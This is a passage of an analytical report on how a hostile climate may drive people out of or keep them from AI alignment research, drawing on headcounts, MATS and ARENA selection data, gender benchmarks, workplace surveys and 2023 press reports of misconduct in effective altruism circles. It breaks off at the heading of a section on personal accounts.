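# Attrition and exclusion in the alignment research workforce

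## How can a hostile climate limit alignment research?

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is part of technical AI safety, and published headcounts rarely separate the two. People in the field try to understand how AI models work internally, test them for dangerous abilities, and look for training and supervision methods that will still work on more capable systems. They work at AI companies, nonprofits, universities and government institutes.

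Alignment research is a small enough field that a few dozen people make a difference. Some researchers may leave because of how colleagues behave, and others may never apply because they expect similar behavior. There is little direct data on how often this happens in alignment research, so any estimate has to rely on evidence from other sciences and workplaces.

Climate here means how people in a workplace or community experience being treated by one another, from respect to harassment. Attrition means people leaving the field, so a researcher who moves from OpenAI's safety staff to Anthropic's does not count. Exclusion means that people cannot enter the field or participate fully, whether because of rejection, how they are treated, or what they expect to encounter.

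### How large the field is

Technical AI safety had about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs, each equal to one person working full time) in 2022 and about 600 in 2025, according to one public headcount. The headcount also included about 500 FTEs in non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, in 2025. Its compiler searched the web, with help from an AI research tool, and found 70 organisations that do technical safety work. The compiler estimated their staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then chose the final figures by intuition. The estimates were 40 FTEs for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI.

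This method counts people at organisations known for AI safety. It misses academics who work on safety under another label, and several readers of the count thought this omission was larger than the opposite error of including staff who do something else. It probably misses Chinese institutes too. The total has doubled since 2022, but the later count covered more organisations, so the two figures are not quite comparable. One reader noticed that each revision had also raised the figures for earlier years, and inferred that the true current total might be 50 to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 people.

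No full recount for 2026 has appeared, but a March column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, provides a partial one. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an unsigned summary of the column, Olson counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with about 200 of them at OpenAI. The 2025 headcount had 85 people at the first three companies. Replacing those 85 with Olson's figure raises the total from about 600 to about 900. However, nobody has said what Olson counted as safety work, and some of the 373 may do jobs that few would call alignment research.

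Conference papers are also evidence of a larger field. A language model classified every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences by its title and abstract. It labelled 8.3% of the 2026 papers as AI safety, compared with 0.3% in 2019. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with full text available, only 150 had a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder. The category was broad, and many of those papers probably came from people who write about safety only once. Even so, 600 looks more like a lower bound than a central estimate.

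None of these totals shows how many people have left. A net gain of 300 FTEs in three years could mean that 30 people quit and 330 joined, or that 200 quit and 500 joined. In a field that grows by a fifth each year, heavy attrition could go unnoticed for a long time.

### Four routes of loss

A hostile climate can keep some people from ever applying to alignment programmes. For example, a doctoral student in machine learning might pick another topic after two friends tell her that men pestered them at alignment meetups, and no programme would have any record of her. Applying takes a lot of time even for people who expect to be welcome. The *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) describes an unsuccessful applicant to MATS, a large fellowship that trains new AI safety researchers under mentors, who logged about 22 hours on an application that included a coding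 assessment, a work test and a request for two references. Someone who half expects to be treated badly has good reason to spend those hours elsewhere.

Others apply and are rejected, and past treatment can contribute to this by affecting their references. A candidate who once complained about a supervisor's conduct has one fewer senior person to vouch for her, and may lose the place to somebody with the same record and a warmer letter. The rejection itself can do further harm. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a review of letters from about 20 organisations, updated in September 2026, found that many programmes send the same letter to applicants who nearly got in and to those with no real prospect. The author worries that good candidates read this letter as a sign that they should leave AI safety altogether, but bases this on personal experience and conversations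 with colleagues, and has no count of how many leave.

A hostile climate can also drive out people who already work in the field. For example, a researcher might report a colleague for harassment, see nothing happen, and take an ordinary software job. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. Up to a fifth did not, but the figure doesn't show how many of them left because of mistreatment and how many found better pay or more interesting work.

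The last way a hostile climate can limit research is the hardest to see, because the researcher stays and headcounts still include him as one full-time equivalent. He might, for example, stop going to the weekly meeting where a senior colleague belittles him, hear about new results late, and let a joint project lapse.

Most rejections and many departures have ordinary causes, so comparisons between groups are better evidence about climate than raw totals. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who are successful, and its exit rate is the share of its members who leave in a year. The exit ratio is one group's exit rate divided by another's. If 12% of women and 8% of men left a field in a given year, the ratio of women's exit rate to men's would be 1.5. A high ratio does not identify the cause, because pay, childcare, visas and short contracts can all raise it without anyone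 behaving badly.

### Why the stage matters

Entry-level programs attract far more applicants than they have places for. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* describes how the summer 2026 cohort was selected. A language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell short, automated scoring against fixed criteria then cut the pool by more than half, and mentors chose from the rest.

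| Stage, MATS summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Other programmes are even more selective, and many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Even so, by one estimate, research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, several times the 2025 headcount in full-time equivalents.

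In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that organisations lack experienced researchers who can supervise newcomers. Money does not solve this quickly, because each senior researcher can guide only so many juniors before the quality of supervision falls. Organisations respond by hiring only people who need little guidance. These were impressions from interviews, not measurements, and MATS runs a training programme whose case for funding depends partly on such findings. Still, the account fits the fact that fellowships are crowded while senior posts go unfilled.

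How much the field loses when someone leaves depends heavily on when they leave. If an applicant with an offer withdraws from MATS, the programme can offer the place to someone on its waiting list, which in summer 2026 held 63 people whom at least one team had thought good enough to rank. The field then loses the difference between the applicant and the replacement, which may be slight because selection methods predict later performance only moderately well. When a mentor leaves, the field loses research experience that took years to build, along with the training places the mentor supervised. Each cohort has about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows, and there are three cohorts a year, so a mentor who takes part every time accounts for three or four places annually.

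MATS accepted only 27% of the mentors who applied for its winter 2026 programme, so there are possible replacements for mentors as well, though perhaps weaker ones. Some junior fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for because too few applicants meet their standard, so when a strong candidate stays away, a place goes unfilled. Today's applicants are also the only source of future mentors trained within the field, so a loss that seems minor in its first year can become serious later.

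Experienced staff who build safety measures into commercial models are also hard to replace. They have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at everything else, and MATS notes that nobody can learn this work outside the companies that do it. Those companies fill such posts mostly from their own engineers. The interviewees also expected AI tools to reduce the demand for junior technical work within two to five years, while judgment about which research to pursue becomes more valuable. If they are right, losing a veteran will do even more harm, compared with losing a newcomer, than it does now.

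### What a complaint can cost

An alignment researcher who complains about a manager and suffers for it has fewer places to go than a software engineer, who can usually find work among thousands of firms where nobody knows them or the manager. More than half of the 70 organisations in the 2025 headcount had five or fewer full-time-equivalent staff. An organisation that small may have no personnel department, and the person who handles complaints may be the one the complaint is about.

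Funding is even more concentrated. Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, probably provides well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants. An independent researcher who falls out with one of these grantmakers has few others to ask for funding.

In interviews by MATS, the strongest signal for employers was having worked with a candidate directly or hearing a firm endorsement from a trusted colleague, which counted for more than credentials, job interviews or publications. This makes sense for employers who have no time to supervise new hires. But someone thinking of reporting a well-regarded researcher may depend on that researcher and the researcher's friends for her next job. They can hurt her chances without open retaliation by giving a lukewarm reference, and she will probably never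 learn of it. Some interviewees wanted mentors to write standardised evaluations of every fellow, which would help unknown candidates from little-known universities but would also give mentors more power over the fellows they supervise.

Work and private life also overlap. Many alignment researchers and funders came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning, and whose members are often friends as well as colleagues. Training programmes can also house participants together. MATS offered its autumn 2026 fellows housing, meals and travel on top of a stipend of $5,000 a month. This support opens the fellowship to people who could not otherwise afford ten weeks away, but fellows in conflict may still see each other at meals, and those who leave the programme may lose their housing.

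It is unknown how often such pressures silence anyone in alignment research. The nearest recent case involves complaints about the safety of AI systems, not harassment. *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI said in October that their dismissals could discourage staff from raising concerns and from working with independent experts. The three were parties to the dispute. A firm that punished one kind of complaint might well discourage the other, but their statement is not evidence that this has happened.

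A small field could also protect people. Word of misconduct travels fast where everyone knows everyone, and a funder that supplies most of the money could refuse to support an organisation that tolerates abuse. Experienced researchers are scarce enough that they can leave a bad workplace and quickly find another. But the same scarcity protects senior offenders, because they are hard to replace, and it doesn't help junior researchers, who are the most likely to need help.

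### Whom the evidence covers

Most of the evidence on climate and careers concerns women, who are a minority in alignment research, and some covers racial and ethnic minorities. Much less covers disabled people, gay and transgender researchers, or people whose views about AI risk differ from their colleagues'. Findings about women do not necessarily apply to these other groups. A man from a country with few alignment researchers may be kept out of the field by visa problems long before he could encounter a hostile climate.

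Whether a group is underrepresented also depends on the population it is compared with. Women could be scarcer in alignment research than among all adults but no scarcer than among machine-learning staff. In that case, most of the loss would have happened in schools, universities and the technology industry, and better conduct inside alignment organisations could reverse only part of it.

Surveys of current researchers are subject to survivorship bias because they miss people who have left, and those with the worst experiences are the most likely to be missing. A field could score well on such a survey because it treats people decently or because the people it treated badly have left.

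## Who does alignment research, and at which stage do groups thin out?

In 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed people in the field and found almost nine men for every woman (*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*). The company posted the survey on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two websites where people discuss AI risk and effective altruism, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. About 125 alignment researchers took part. Most were under 30, 40% had been in the field for at least two years, and 18% led or helped lead an organisation. About 55% described themselves as progressive, and four people as conservative.

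A ratio of nine men to one woman in a sample of 125 means about a dozen women, and five more would have lowered the ratio to about 6 to 1. The company also limited the survey to researchers who were then on grant funding, which fits independent researchers better than salaried staff at AI companies. People from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did respond, but no respondent named Google DeepMind as an employer. Anyone who works on alignment without reading either forum probably never saw the survey. It is best treated as a record of who was active on those forums in 2024.

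### Applicants, scholars and mentors in one winter

MATS replied to the survey with figures from its winter 2023–24 programme. Women were about 18% of applicants, 20% of scholars (its name for fellows at the time) and 8% of mentors. They did at least as well as men in selection, but their share fell between scholars and mentors.

That drop depends on very few people. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) reports 63 scholars and 20 mentors, so a ratio of 12 men to 1 woman among mentors means that one or two were women. If MATS had picked 20 mentors at random from a population with the same share of women as that winter's applicants, two or fewer would have been women more than a quarter of the time. The mentor ratio is consistent with a field that loses women at more senior levels, but it could also be due to chance.

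MATS reported 2.6 male applicants for every female applicant to its summer 2024 programme, or 28% women, and suggested that the mix of people entering the field was changing quickly. The rise in the share of women was probably less sudden than it looked. Only 719 of the roughly 2,060 applicants to that programme and the next one shared their gender, and the share of women fell back to 24% in the second.

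### Selection at MATS since late 2024

The best data on who gets in come from MATS's own records. In May 2026, MATS (2026) ran 31 analyses of its past cohorts to help design its autumn selection. One of them, *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, gives the number of men and women who applied to each of four cohorts and the number who "passed the mentors' bar", meaning they were judged good enough but not necessarily offered a place.

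| MATS cohort | Men applying | Women applying | Women's share of applicants | Men who passed | Women who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 377 | 126 | 24% | 31 (8.2%) | 14 (11.1%) |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 597 | 228 | 27% | 42 (7.0%) | 12 (5.3%) |
| 9 (winter 2026) | 484 | 205 | 29% | 45 (9.3%) | 21 (10.2%) |
| 10 (summer 2026) | 918 | 430 | 31% | 76 (8.3%) | 30 (7.0%) |
| All four | 2,376 | 989 | 29% | 194 (8.2%) | 77 (7.8%) |

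Women passed more often than men in two cohorts and less often in the other two. If they had passed at the men's rate in every cohort, 81 would have passed instead of 77. With numbers this small, the true selection rate for women could be about a quarter lower or higher than the men's. A large disadvantage for women at this stage looks unlikely, but a moderate one is possible. Of the 70 non-binary applicants, 7 passed, too few to compare with the other groups.

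Cohort 10 was also the first with a central review. Until then each stream (a mentor or team of mentors) had mostly reviewed its own applicants, although MATS had centralised part of the process for cohort 9. The new process was partly blinded, so reviewers did not see some information about applicants. Women had passed slightly more often than men before the change and passed slightly less often after it, but chance could easily explain both differences. This is weak evidence about blinding in either direction, because the scoring method and the size of the applicant pool changed at the same time. Researchers in other fields have run better-controlled trials of blinding.

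Missing data are a bigger problem than chance. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 2,210 completed applications for cohort 10, but MATS knew the gender of only 1,373 of those applicants. If the other 38% were all men or all women, the true share of women would be 19% or 57%. Neither extreme is plausible, and the share of women among applicants whose gender was known has risen steadily since cohort 7, but a rise of seven points could partly reflect who chose to answer. In the three earlier cohorts, gender was unknown for even more of the applicants, at 41 to 46%.

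For cohorts 7 and 8, MATS also had no direct record of who met the mentors' standard, so it used a substitute measure. The comparison of cohorts 9 and 10 is therefore more reliable than the total for all four cohorts.

Equal selection rates do not prove equal treatment, because nobody has adjusted them for qualifications. Suppose that women apply only when they are very sure of their record, while men apply even when they are unsure. The women who apply would then be stronger on average and should pass more often. If they passed at the same rate as men, reviewers would be holding them to a higher standard. Conversely, if outreach to women brought in many applicants with little experience, equal rates could mean that reviewers were favouring women.

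Some selection criteria could disadvantage a group without any reviewer intending it. In an analysis of three cohorts, MATS found that scores on a commercial coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated the fellows' work. If women or career changers scored lower on that test, MATS would have turned some of them away for no gain in quality. The analysis recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight. It also found that references from people at AI safety organisations were the type most strongly associated with success. Relying on those references helps applicants who already know someone in the field.

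### ARENA's courses in 2026

ARENA, a London course that teaches machine-learning skills for safety work, has a similar share of women. Its January–February 2026 round had 10 women among 29 participants, up from 6 of 27 in the previous round, and its May–June round had 7 of 26. Women made up 31% of participants across the two 2026 rounds, the same share as among MATS's summer applicants. The number of women changed by only three or four from round to round, which is too small a difference to show a trend.

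ARENA received about 370 applications for the first of these rounds and 571 for the second, but its reports do not give the applicants' gender, so its selection rates by gender cannot be compared with those of MATS. Of the 69 people ARENA selected from the two rounds, 17 could not attend because of personal circumstances. Spending five weeks in another country is harder for someone with young children or an uncertain visa. Counting these withdrawals by gender and nationality would take ARENA little effort and would cover a stage for which there are no published data.

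ARENA advertises through what it calls relatively narrow channels, such as the job board of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, AI safety groups and its own mailing list. This brings in people who already know the subject, which a short course needs. It also means the applicants resemble the existing community more than they resemble the full pool of people who could do the work.

### Which population to compare with

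Women are about half of all adults, so by that standard they are scarce at every stage. But the few adults who could take up technical alignment research without years of training are mostly in computer science or the AI industry, and several sources give the share of women there. Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) reported LinkedIn figures on new hires in the United States. Carrier Management (2026) gave women's share of existing AI jobs, which was slightly higher at companies outside the AI industry (31%) than at AI companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, covers people who publish AI research, file patents or release models. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* reports data collected each year from university computing departments.

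| Population | Women | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New US hires for AI roles, 2025 | 26% | Axios |
| New US hires as "member of technical staff", 2025 | 18% | Axios |
| Staff in AI roles at AI companies | 27% | Carrier Management |
| Leading AI authors and inventors in the US, 2025 | 28% | Stanford HAI |
| Computer science doctoral students, 2025 | 25% | CRA |
| MATS applicants of known gender, summer 2026 | 31% | MATS |
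| ARENA participants, 2026 | 31% | ARENA |
| MATS mentors, winter 2023–24 | 8% | MATS |

By these benchmarks, women are not scarce among newcomers to alignment research, and may be slightly more common than in AI generally. Most of the gap between 31% and 50% arose earlier, in schools, universities and the technology industry. The lowest benchmark in the table is the most relevant to jobs at AI companies. "Member of technical staff" is a common title in AI labs for people who combine research and engineering, and a company that hires safety staff from its own engineers is choosing from a pool with few women.

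The comparison makes the technical side of the field look somewhat better than it is, because MATS also takes applicants for policy and strategy. Relative to their share of all applicants, women were most overrepresented among those interested in AI governance, so they probably make up less than 31% of applicants for technical work alone. The EA community is another possible benchmark. AE Studio surveyed about 250 of its members at the same time and found two men for every woman, or 33% women. The share of women was much lower among the alignment researchers who answered AE Studio in 2024, but it is close to 33% among the newcomers of 2026.

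Matching the AI industry does not prove that alignment research treats women well. If hostile conduct has already pushed women out of the industry, the benchmark is too low. A field with an unusually good climate might also attract more than its share of the women who remain in computing, in which case 31% could be a poor result.

### Why the senior ranks are more male

Women make up 8% of mentors, which is below every benchmark in the table, but with only 20 mentors, chance could explain some or all of the gap. AE Studio's sample, in which 60% had less than two years' experience, also had a higher share of men than today's applicants.

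The simplest explanation is that senior people entered the field when fewer women did. University computing departments have a similar pattern. In CRA's *Faculty Demographics*, women made up 28% of assistant professors in 2025, 23% of associate professors and 20% of full professors. Much of this gap looks like a delay. Among departments that reported every year, women were 24.8% of assistant professors in 2020, and many of those people will since have become associate professors, a rank where women now hold 23.2% of posts. Women's share of full professors rose from 16.1% to 20.1% over the same five years. These figures don't track individual careers, so departures and new hires could be cancelling each other out.

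In alignment research, the evidence for such a delay is weaker. When MATS asked whether experienced respondents were more often men, AE Studio answered that there were no major differences. But it also reported splitting the sample by experience. In what were apparently the newer groups, the ratio of men to women was about 5 to 1 when the split was at six months and about 8 to 1 when it was at one year. The other groups stayed at about 9 to 1. A delay would produce this pattern, but so could a difference of only a few women. The rise in women's share of MATS applicants, from 18% in winter 2023–24 to 31% in summer 2026, is better evidence that entry has changed. Anyone who was already a mentor in 2023 had entered before that rise.

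MATS could also test this explanation. Alignment careers move much faster than academic ones, and a fellow can become a mentor within a few years. If delay alone explains the low share of women among mentors, that share should now be rising towards 20% or more. MATS has about 100 mentors in each cohort, enough to distinguish 8% from 20%, but no newer mentor ratio appears to be public.

Women may also leave the field more often than men, though no one has published exit rates by gender for alignment research. Suppose that people entered at 4 men to 1 woman, like the MATS scholars, and that five years later the ratio among those who remained was 12 to 1. If 8% of the men left each year, about 26% of the women would have had to leave each year to produce that change, more than three times the men's rate. It is hard to believe that a loss that large would have gone unnoticed, even in a field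 that keeps such poor records. A smaller difference in exit rates could still account for part of the gap.

Short organised a programme for women in alignment, partly to help retain qualified women who "may otherwise consider leaving". She based it mainly on interviews with women in alignment research and in EA, but gave no figures for how many had considered leaving or left. Unequal promotion would produce the same male senior ranks even if no women left, for example if women stayed in junior posts or if fewer of them were accepted as mentors. Knowing how many women apply to become MATS mentors, and how many are accepted, would help to separate these possibilities.

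The third explanation is that men and women choose different topics. Among the 719 MATS applicants who shared their gender, mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, was the interest most skewed towards men. There is a similar split in the neighbouring field of language processing, where *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026) found that women were 40% of researchers working on bias and 20% of those working on sentiment analysis, which classifies the opinions in a text. If interpretability has more senior posts than governance, women will make up a smaller share of senior staff even if every subfield treats them fairly.

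Differences in research interests do not explain the winter 2023–24 figures very well, however. MATS scholars work on their mentors' topics, so the two groups were spread over the same research areas, yet 20% of scholars were women, compared with about 8% of mentors. Interests could explain that gap only if the women clustered in a few streams with many scholars each. Climate may also shape interests. A student who would have enjoyed interpretability might choose governance after an unpleasant meeting, and a survey would record this as a preference.

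Of the three explanations, a delay from older cohorts has the most support. Chance may account for much of what remains, and unequal leaving has hardly been tested.

### Race, country, discipline, age and disability

MATS asks applicants about race, but according to its analysis the results are hard to interpret because most groups were small and many answers were missing for cohort 9. There is no reliable figure for the share of Black or Hispanic researchers in the field. In American computing departments, both groups become scarce well before the stage at which people could apply to MATS. In the CRA's 2025 counts, Black applicants submitted about 5% of US-resident doctoral applications where race was known and received 6% of the offers, while 2.6% of US-resident faculty of known race were Black. Hispanic people submitted 7% of the applications, received 6% of the offers and made up 3% of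 the faculty. Older cohorts probably also explain some of the decline from applicants to faculty.

*Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of race in AI safety research, examined 2,182 safety papers and found that none named Black or African-diaspora communities. A shortage of Black researchers might contribute to that, but the study covered only the papers and doesn't measure how many Black researchers there are.

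Information on participants' countries consists mostly of lists. Participants in ARENA's first 2026 round came from the United Kingdom, the European Union, other parts of Scandinavia, the United States, Canada, Russia, Turkey and Argentina. The second round also had participants from India, but none from Russia or Turkey. Neither list includes China or any African country. Stanford HAI's count of leading AI authors and inventors, which leaves out China, gives an idea of where potential recruits live, with about 220,500 in the United States, 50,500 in India and 34,400 in the United Kingdom. A programme that recruited in proportion to these figures would have more participants from India than from the United Kingdom, but ARENA does not say how many of its participants came from each country.

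More detailed figures exist for language processing, grouped by the continent of each researcher's institution. *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* recorded no researchers at South American institutions in any of 15 research topics, and researchers at African institutions in only two, at 2% each. A Nigerian researcher at an American university would count as North American, so these figures reflect where the jobs are more than where people come from.

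Between cohorts 6 and 9 of MATS, the share of applicants at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28%, and the share at bachelor's level fell from 44% to 35%. MATS nevertheless concluded that its applicants were becoming less formally credentialed. It may have relied on cohort 10, where the doctoral share appears to fall to 8%, but the percentages for that cohort add up to only 75%. At ARENA, 7 of 29 participants in the first round of 2026 held or were working towards a doctorate, compared with 12 of 26 in the second. Their fields included epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics.

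MATS's scoring puts applicants from distant disciplines at a disadvantage. For its empirical track, research skills make up 50% of an applicant's score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS multiplies the research part by 0.85 if the applicant's experience is in an adjacent area and by 0.6 if it is in a distant one, so a psychologist with a perfect research record could earn only 30 of the 50 points for research. This may be sensible, since mentors need people who can start quickly, but in May 2026 MATS had no ratings of work by the cohort selected this way and could not yet check whether the multiplier helps it pick better researchers. Respondents to AE Studio's survey named psychology, law and philosophy among the disciplines they wanted more of.

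Newcomers are young, according to the sources. Most of AE Studio's respondents were under 30, and the great majority of ARENA's participants in early 2026 were in their mid-twenties to early thirties. None of the sources gives selection rates by age, so it is unclear whether older people apply and are rejected or do not apply.

The MATS analysis of demographic outcomes, the ARENA reports and AE Studio's main findings contain nothing on disability or sexual orientation. Even if programmes collected such data, small numbers would make them hard to use. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025), a pilot survey of the whole AI community, compared only groups with at least 30 respondents, so it could not analyse the answers of its 25 transgender respondents. The dozen or so women in AE Studio's alignment survey would also have been too few to analyse under that rule.

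## How are people treated in alignment research and the communities around it?

Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of how people are treated in alignment research. Such a survey would need a random sample from a list of people who work or have worked in the field. MATS could survey its own alumni, but that would miss everyone who entered by another route.

The available evidence comes from groups close to alignment research. Researchers have surveyed and interviewed AI staff in general, and the effective altruism movement has surveyed its members for years. Journalists have reported allegations of sexual misconduct, and a few people have published accounts of their experiences. The surveys cover the most people, but most of them probably don't work on alignment. The source closest to alignment research is one woman's account of her career.

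### AI workplaces in general

Between November 2023 and March 2024, Women in Machine Learning and several other groups for underrepresented people in AI ran a survey called AI Community Pulse. According to *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace*, 1,260 people responded and 796 completed it. Of those, 56% worked or studied at universities and the rest were in industry.

The typical respondent agreed with positive statements about belonging, pay, career growth and the handling of misconduct at their employer. "I can report misconduct without fear of retaliation" was among the statements that drew the most disagreement.

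Still, 152 respondents (19%) had thought several times a year or more about leaving their employer for reasons related to diversity and inclusion, including 41 who had thought about it several times a month or more. About two thirds of all respondents had never considered it, and the rest gave no usable answer. The survey did not track who left, and most people who change employers stay in AI, so the 19% is not an exit rate. The question also did not specify what the problem was, so a respondent who thought the employer did too much about diversity could have given the same answer as one who had faced discrimination.

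Microaggressions, meaning small slights and acts of bias, were much more common. 384 respondents said they had experienced them because they belonged to an underrepresented group, and 327 said they never had. Based on the published counts, more than half of the women and non-binary respondents had experienced them, compared with at most 30% of the men.

The organisers recruited mainly through the groups' own mailing lists and events, so 61% of respondents were women, compared with about 22% of the AI workforce. This inflates the overall figures. If women had made up 22% of respondents, and the rates among women and among other respondents had stayed the same, about 36% would have reported microaggressions instead of 48%.

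That adjustment does not correct for self-selection. People who have been treated badly have more reason to fill in a survey about it. The results hint at this, as respondents who declined to state their gender, race, sexual orientation or disability status gave more favourable answers than any other group. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* suggests that many of them felt less concerned by the topic and took part for the prize draw. If so, a random sample of AI staff would probably give more favourable answers than this one did.

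The survey is also one of the few sources on disability. Respondents with a disability or chronic condition thought about leaving more often than others, and the difference was too large to attribute to chance. Of the 92 people in this group, 46% did not feel comfortable discussing their difficulties with their employer. About 41% of those who answered a related question were not confident they could ask for adjustments without harming their careers.

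Google DeepMind is the only leading AI lab with its own result; OpenAI and Anthropic had too few respondents to report. DeepMind's 67 respondents gave slightly better scores than people elsewhere, though chance could explain the difference. DeepMind had about 30 full-time-equivalent technical safety staff in the 2025 headcount, so most of the 67 probably worked on something else.

For *Beyond a Neutral Tool or Teammate*, Duan, Freeman and McNeese (2026) interviewed 30 AI professionals, 22 of them women. Almost all the women said that men often interrupted or talked over them. Some said that colleagues ignored their ideas, and some of the men described teams that brushed off a woman's suggestion until a man repeated it. One man recalled a female engineer who raised an urgent safety concern in a meeting but was taken seriously only after she raised it privately. Over time, some women stopped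 raising points in groups and used private messages instead, which gave them less influence over decisions, though a headcount would still include them.

Duan and colleagues prioritized interviewees from mostly male teams, so their interviews can't show how common such conduct is. Alignment teams are also mostly male, and those inside AI companies share managers and HR departments with other staff, so the findings are fairly likely to apply to company teams. They are less informative about independent researchers and nonprofits with five employees, where a dispute may involve a funder or a housemate instead of a line manager.

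### Satisfaction and intention to stay in effective altruism

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, runs a regular survey of EA members that does not single out alignment researchers. Respondents rated their satisfaction with the community from 1 to 10 and how likely they were to still be involved in three years from 1 to 7.

| EA Survey question | Men | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, 2022 | 7.31 | 6.93 |
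| Satisfaction, 2024 | 7.24 | 6.88 |
| Likelihood of staying, 2022 | 5.48 | 5.26 |
| Likelihood of staying, 2024 | 5.58 | 5.41 |

Men were more satisfied in both years and more likely to expect to stay. The differences were small but statistically significant, and they remained after Rethink Priorities adjusted for age, engagement and other factors. The 0.17-point gap in intention to stay is about a sixth of a standard deviation, judging by the spread of answers in 2022.

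White and non-white respondents gave almost the same answers to both questions. Combining all non-white respondents could hide differences between them, but the groups are too small to analyze separately with reliable results. The 2022 survey had only 34 Black respondents.

Two groups can have similar averages but differ more in the share of people close to leaving. In 2024, 4.7% of respondents thought they were unlikely to stay. The published results do not break down this figure by gender, but suppose, for illustration, that two-thirds of the movement were men, and that 4% of men and 6% of everyone else gave this answer. The total would still be about 4.7%, but if all of these people left, the exit rate for everyone else would be 1.5 times the rate for men.

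Respondents who gave AI risk a high priority tended to be more satisfied with the community, which suggests that people interested in alignment are no less happy with it than other members. Highly engaged members were more likely than less engaged members to say that EA had harmed their mental health (18% compared with 9%), but also more likely to say that it had helped (40% compared with 33%). Alignment researchers who work for EA organisations are probably in the highly engaged group.

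Survivorship bias makes these results hard to interpret. Suppose a community has 100 women, of whom 90 would rate it 7 and 10 who have been harassed would rate it 3, for an average of 6.6. If those 10 leave before the next survey, the average rises to 7.0, even though nobody's treatment has improved. A stable score could therefore mean that little has changed, or that unhappy members are leaving about as fast as others become unhappy.

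Some dissatisfied members appear to stay in the community. In 2024, members who had joined before 2010 rated it 6.25 on average, compared with 7.55 among those who joined that year. If dissatisfied members all left, the pre-2010 group should be unusually content, because its members have had the most time to leave.

The 2019 EA Survey got around part of the problem by asking members about people who had left. Of the 1,553 who answered, 27% knew somebody who had once been engaged in EA and no longer was. Those who could describe such a person chose from a list of possible reasons:

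| Reason an acquaintance left | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Lack of interest in EA's ideas | 31% |
| Bad experiences with other members | 30% |
| Lack of ways to put EA into practice | 28% |
| Lack of friends interested in EA | 25% |
| Change in life circumstances | 21% |

Respondents cited bad experiences nearly as often as any other reason, and more often when the person had been highly engaged. But the category included unpleasant online arguments as well as harassment. Respondents could choose several reasons and were guessing at someone else's motives, and several friends may have described the same departure. The question also covered only people the respondent had thought well suited to EA. The answers suggest that treatment is one of the main reasons committed members leave, but they do not show what share of departures it causes.

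Leaving EA is also different from leaving alignment research. A researcher at Google DeepMind can stop attending EA events and keep their job, while someone on a grant from an EA funder may find it much harder to do both. Nobody has counted how many of the people who left EA also left alignment research.

### The press reports of 2023

In February 2023, TIME magazine published allegations of sexual harassment and abuse in effective altruism (EA), based on the accounts of seven women. Bloomberg followed in March with a report on alleged abuse among rationalists, a community around the LessWrong website that took up AI risk early and overlaps with EA in the San Francisco Bay Area. Both reports set off long arguments on the movement's forums.

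Some of the dispute was about which community the incidents belonged to. *EA sexual harassment*, a post published on the EA Forum in May 2026, recalls that people questioned at the time how clearly the cases in TIME related to EA. Anyone counting cases in alignment research would face the same problem. If an AI company employee assaults a startup founder at a party in a house that safety researchers rent, the case could belong to the AI industry, the startup scene, EA or alignment research, though the label may hardly matter to a woman deciding whether to stay. Critics can make the problem look smaller by defining a community narrowly, and journalists can make it look larger by defining one broadly.

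Readers of the Bloomberg report also disagreed about how recent the allegations were. Some considered them old news, while others replied that many of the claims were new. Old cases are weak evidence of the climate today, but people who left because of them may still be absent from the field.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the movement's main conferences and has a community health team that handles reports of misconduct. A member of that team said the TIME article did not accurately convey how the team or the wider community responded to such behaviour. *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (2023) said that organisers could ban people from major professional events, and had done so, but that no organisation controlled the whole movement.

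Later that February, a board member of the UK charity Effective Ventures resigned after reports of sexual misconduct. CEA's community health team had received accusations about this person before the resignation. The charity and its American counterpart, together known as EV, hired a law firm to investigate the person's conduct and the team's response.

The press reports are good evidence that several women said they had been mistreated in circles close to alignment research. They cannot show how common mistreatment was, because journalists look for people with something to report. The reports also had little visible effect on EA Survey results. Average satisfaction was 7.16 in 2022 and 7.11 in 2024, a difference that could be due to chance, and the gap in satisfaction between men and others stayed about the same. Either the events did not change how most members felt, or the members who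 felt most strongly had left before they could be surveyed.

### Personal accounts

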